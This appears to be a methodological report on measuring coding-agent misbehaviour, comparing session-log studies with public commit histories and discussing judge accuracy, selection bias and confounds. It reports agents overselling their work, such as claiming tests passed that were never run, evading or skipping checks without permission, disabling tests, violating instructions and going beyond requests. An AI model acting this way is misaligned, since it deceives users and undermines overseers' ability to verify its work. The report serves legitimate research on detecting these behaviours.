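Session logs record behaviour before people have filtered it. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own work for two kinds of misbehaviour. Overselling means giving the user a better account of the work than the log supports, for example by reporting that a test passed when the agent never ran it. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

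Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged each session against written criteria and marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into live use. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each "severe" verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The team read samples of the flagged sessions and revised the criteria several times.

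| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The team compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled sessions but gives no error rate for it. Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate would distort their measured rate. If the judge flagged 90 percent of severe cases and 1 percent of other sessions, a measured rate of 1.9 percent would mean a true rate of about 1.0 percent. On the other hand, the judge had difficulty detecting lies by omission, because finding them requires checking the whole session for something missing.

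*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions, and the rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with coding agents. The study counted a problem only if the developer objected to it or corrected the agent. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes and then, in a second check, discarded almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118.

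| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent violated an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the technical situation | 11.6% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Agent made an error in running commands or tools | 2.9% |

One episode can involve several problems, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

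Tang and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than the Transluce team did. Two experts reviewed 200 episodes and concluded that 93 percent were genuine. The model's labels matched the experts' agreed labels 82 percent of the time on average, while the experts had initially agreed with each other 78 percent of the time. The model was least accurate on the severity of the damage (64 percent) and the cause of the problem (72 percent), which were also the questions the experts disagreed on most.

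Most of these episodes would be hard to find in a public history. In 90.5 percent, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort or lost trust. Only 1,504 episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and in 91.5 percent of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, as in the date-parser example.

Problems became less frequent per prompt between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Both could still have become less common. For example, if the overall rate halved while the share of violated instructions rose from 30 to 45 percent, violations would have become a quarter less frequent.

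Both studies use SWE-chat, so they are not independent, but they count different things. Tang and colleagues miss any problem that the developer didn't notice or quietly fixed by hand. The Transluce judge could count those cases. It also counted misbehaviour that the agent later repaired, which tends to disappear from a public history. So an agent might evade a check in 15 percent of sessions but leave traces of it in far fewer commits. Both studies are still subject to some selection, since SWE-chat leaves out sessions whose work the developer abandoned.

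### Separating the model from its surroundings

A complete log shows what an agent did, but the user's habits, the instructions or the harness could still have caused it. The Transluce team applied the same criteria to sessions from SWE-chat and from its own work, yet found monitor evasion about 20 times as often in SWE-chat. The people, the tasks and the rules that the agents could break differed between the two groups, and the models may have differed too.

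A single user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. That user's sessions contained detailed rules about code review, which gave the agents more opportunities to violate them. Excluding those 41 cases but still counting the user's other sessions would lower the severe rate from 1.9 to about 1.1 percent. Sessions without any required checks can't contain evasion, so a model can have a low rate simply because its users set few rules.

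Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In SWE-chat, the judge found monitor evasion in 16.0 percent of sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.0 percent of those with the older Opus 4.5. Rates of overselling were almost identical, at 34.5 and 34.3 percent. The newer model may evade checks more often, but its users may also have had stricter rules. The Transluce team warns against comparing the models because users didn't choose them at random.

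Agents' behavior also seems to depend on how people use them. Tang and colleagues found that violated instructions made up 49.5 percent of episodes in command-line sessions but 32.3 percent in code editors. Faulty code made up 8.5 percent of episodes on the command line and 22.9 percent in editors. Developers may give command-line agents longer tasks with more rules, and the two settings also involve different agents. The differences persisted in the SpecStory data alone, so they don't come only from combining two datasets.

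Agents can also appear to differ because they do different kinds of tasks. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that changed tests rose from 31 to 52 percent over 2025. Agents that mainly built features or fixed bugs changed tests more often than those that wrote a lot of documentation. The rise could come from better models, new instructions or developers giving agents different work.

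Tang and colleagues attributed 36.5 percent of episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15.4 percent to an unclear instruction. For 26.9 percent, they couldn't determine the cause even with the log. A public commit rarely contains the instruction, so researchers with only the commit will usually know less about the cause.

The best way to isolate a model's disposition is to give different models the same tasks with the same instructions and harness. The Transluce team recommends this kind of replay for comparing agents. Researchers could approximate it with public histories if a project switched models on a known date and changed nothing else. That is probably rare, since new models often come with new versions of the harness.

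### What public histories are good for

Public histories are the right source for questions about what projects shipped. People who install a program run the published code, however many drafts its developers discarded. A researcher who wants to know how many vulnerabilities reached users can scan that code without estimating k₁ or k₀.

Qi and colleagues found that only about one in nine of the agents' performance fixes included a performance test. In most of the merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they wouldn't warn the project if the slowdown returned. The projects have that problem whether an agent or a person was responsible for the tests.

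A public history can also prove that a behaviour occurs. One clear case is enough if the researcher can rule out that a person made or requested the change. A cloud agent's signed commit with a readable session log would be strong evidence, while a co-author trailer alone would be weak. The number of verified cases is a minimum for how often the behaviour happened.

Finding no cases proves much less than finding some. If researchers examine 1,000 independent commits and find no disabled tests, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate in published commits is below about 0.3 percent. But if people publish changes with disabled tests only a tenth as often as other changes, the true rate could still be as high as 2.9 percent.

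Comparisons within a project are more reliable than absolute rates because some of the selection cancels out. Suppose one agent disables tests in 10 percent of its changes and another in 5 percent, and the same people filter both agents' work, keeping 30 percent of the changes that disable tests and 80 percent of the rest. The visible rates are then 4.0 and 1.9 percent. Both are far too low, but the first agent's odds of disabling tests are still 2.1 times the second's, as they were before filtering.

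The effects of human editing and selection don't cancel out if people treat the agents differently, for example if one agent's users revise its work in private and the other's do so in public pull requests. Comparisons between agents and people have the same problem, because programmers discard many of their own bad ideas before typing anything.

Public histories also cover far more projects than session logs do, and other researchers can check the results against the same commits. This makes them useful for finding patterns to test in logs or experiments.

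### Checks that make a claim stronger

Researchers can't undo curation, but they can find out whether a result depends on it.

| Check | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Compare agents and people within the same projects | Agents may be more common in certain projects |
| Adjust for the size of the change | Larger changes have more room for any behaviour |
| Compare whole pull requests and read the original commits | Squashing changes rates per commit and hides reversals |
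| Recalculate with some "human" commits counted as an agent's | Labels are often missing |
| Repeat the analysis without the largest project or user | One source can dominate the result |
| Read the project's instructions to agents | Developers may have asked for the behaviour |
| Calculate how strong selection would have to be | Curation may explain the result |

Milanese and colleagues' study of 391 Java projects shows how much the first two checks can matter. When changes of the same size were compared within the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported pull requests as for human ones. Without those controls, the rates were nearly equal, at 60.1 percent for agent-supported pull requests and 59.4 percent for human ones.

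Combining two projects can hide a difference. In a simple example, people make half of their changes in each project, while agents make a quarter of theirs in project A and the rest in project B.

| | Project A | Project B | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's changes that include tests | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Agents' changes that include tests | 90% | 50% | 60% |

Agents include tests more often in both projects, but the combined rates are equal because agents do most of their work in the project that tests less.

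Milanese and colleagues also used several kinds of label and measured the net effect of each pull request, so the merge method didn't affect the size of a change. They found that agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than human ones but modified and deleted them less often. The size and sometimes the direction of these differences varied considerably between projects. This is a reason for caution about dispositions, because a stable tendency of the model should appear in most settings. The study also covers only merged pull requests, so it can't show whether projects rejected agents' work more or less often when it included tests.

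The most useful check would be to measure k₁ and k₀ directly. Baumann and colleagues have already linked session logs to commits in SWE-chat, so a researcher could find 200 agent changes there that disabled a test and count how many of them developers committed with the test still disabled. If developers committed 60 that way, k₁ would be 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points. With k₀ at 80 percent, a visible rate of 4.0 percent would then correspond to a true rate of roughly 8 to 12 percent. This estimate would still omit abandoned sessions and would apply only to developers who publish their logs.
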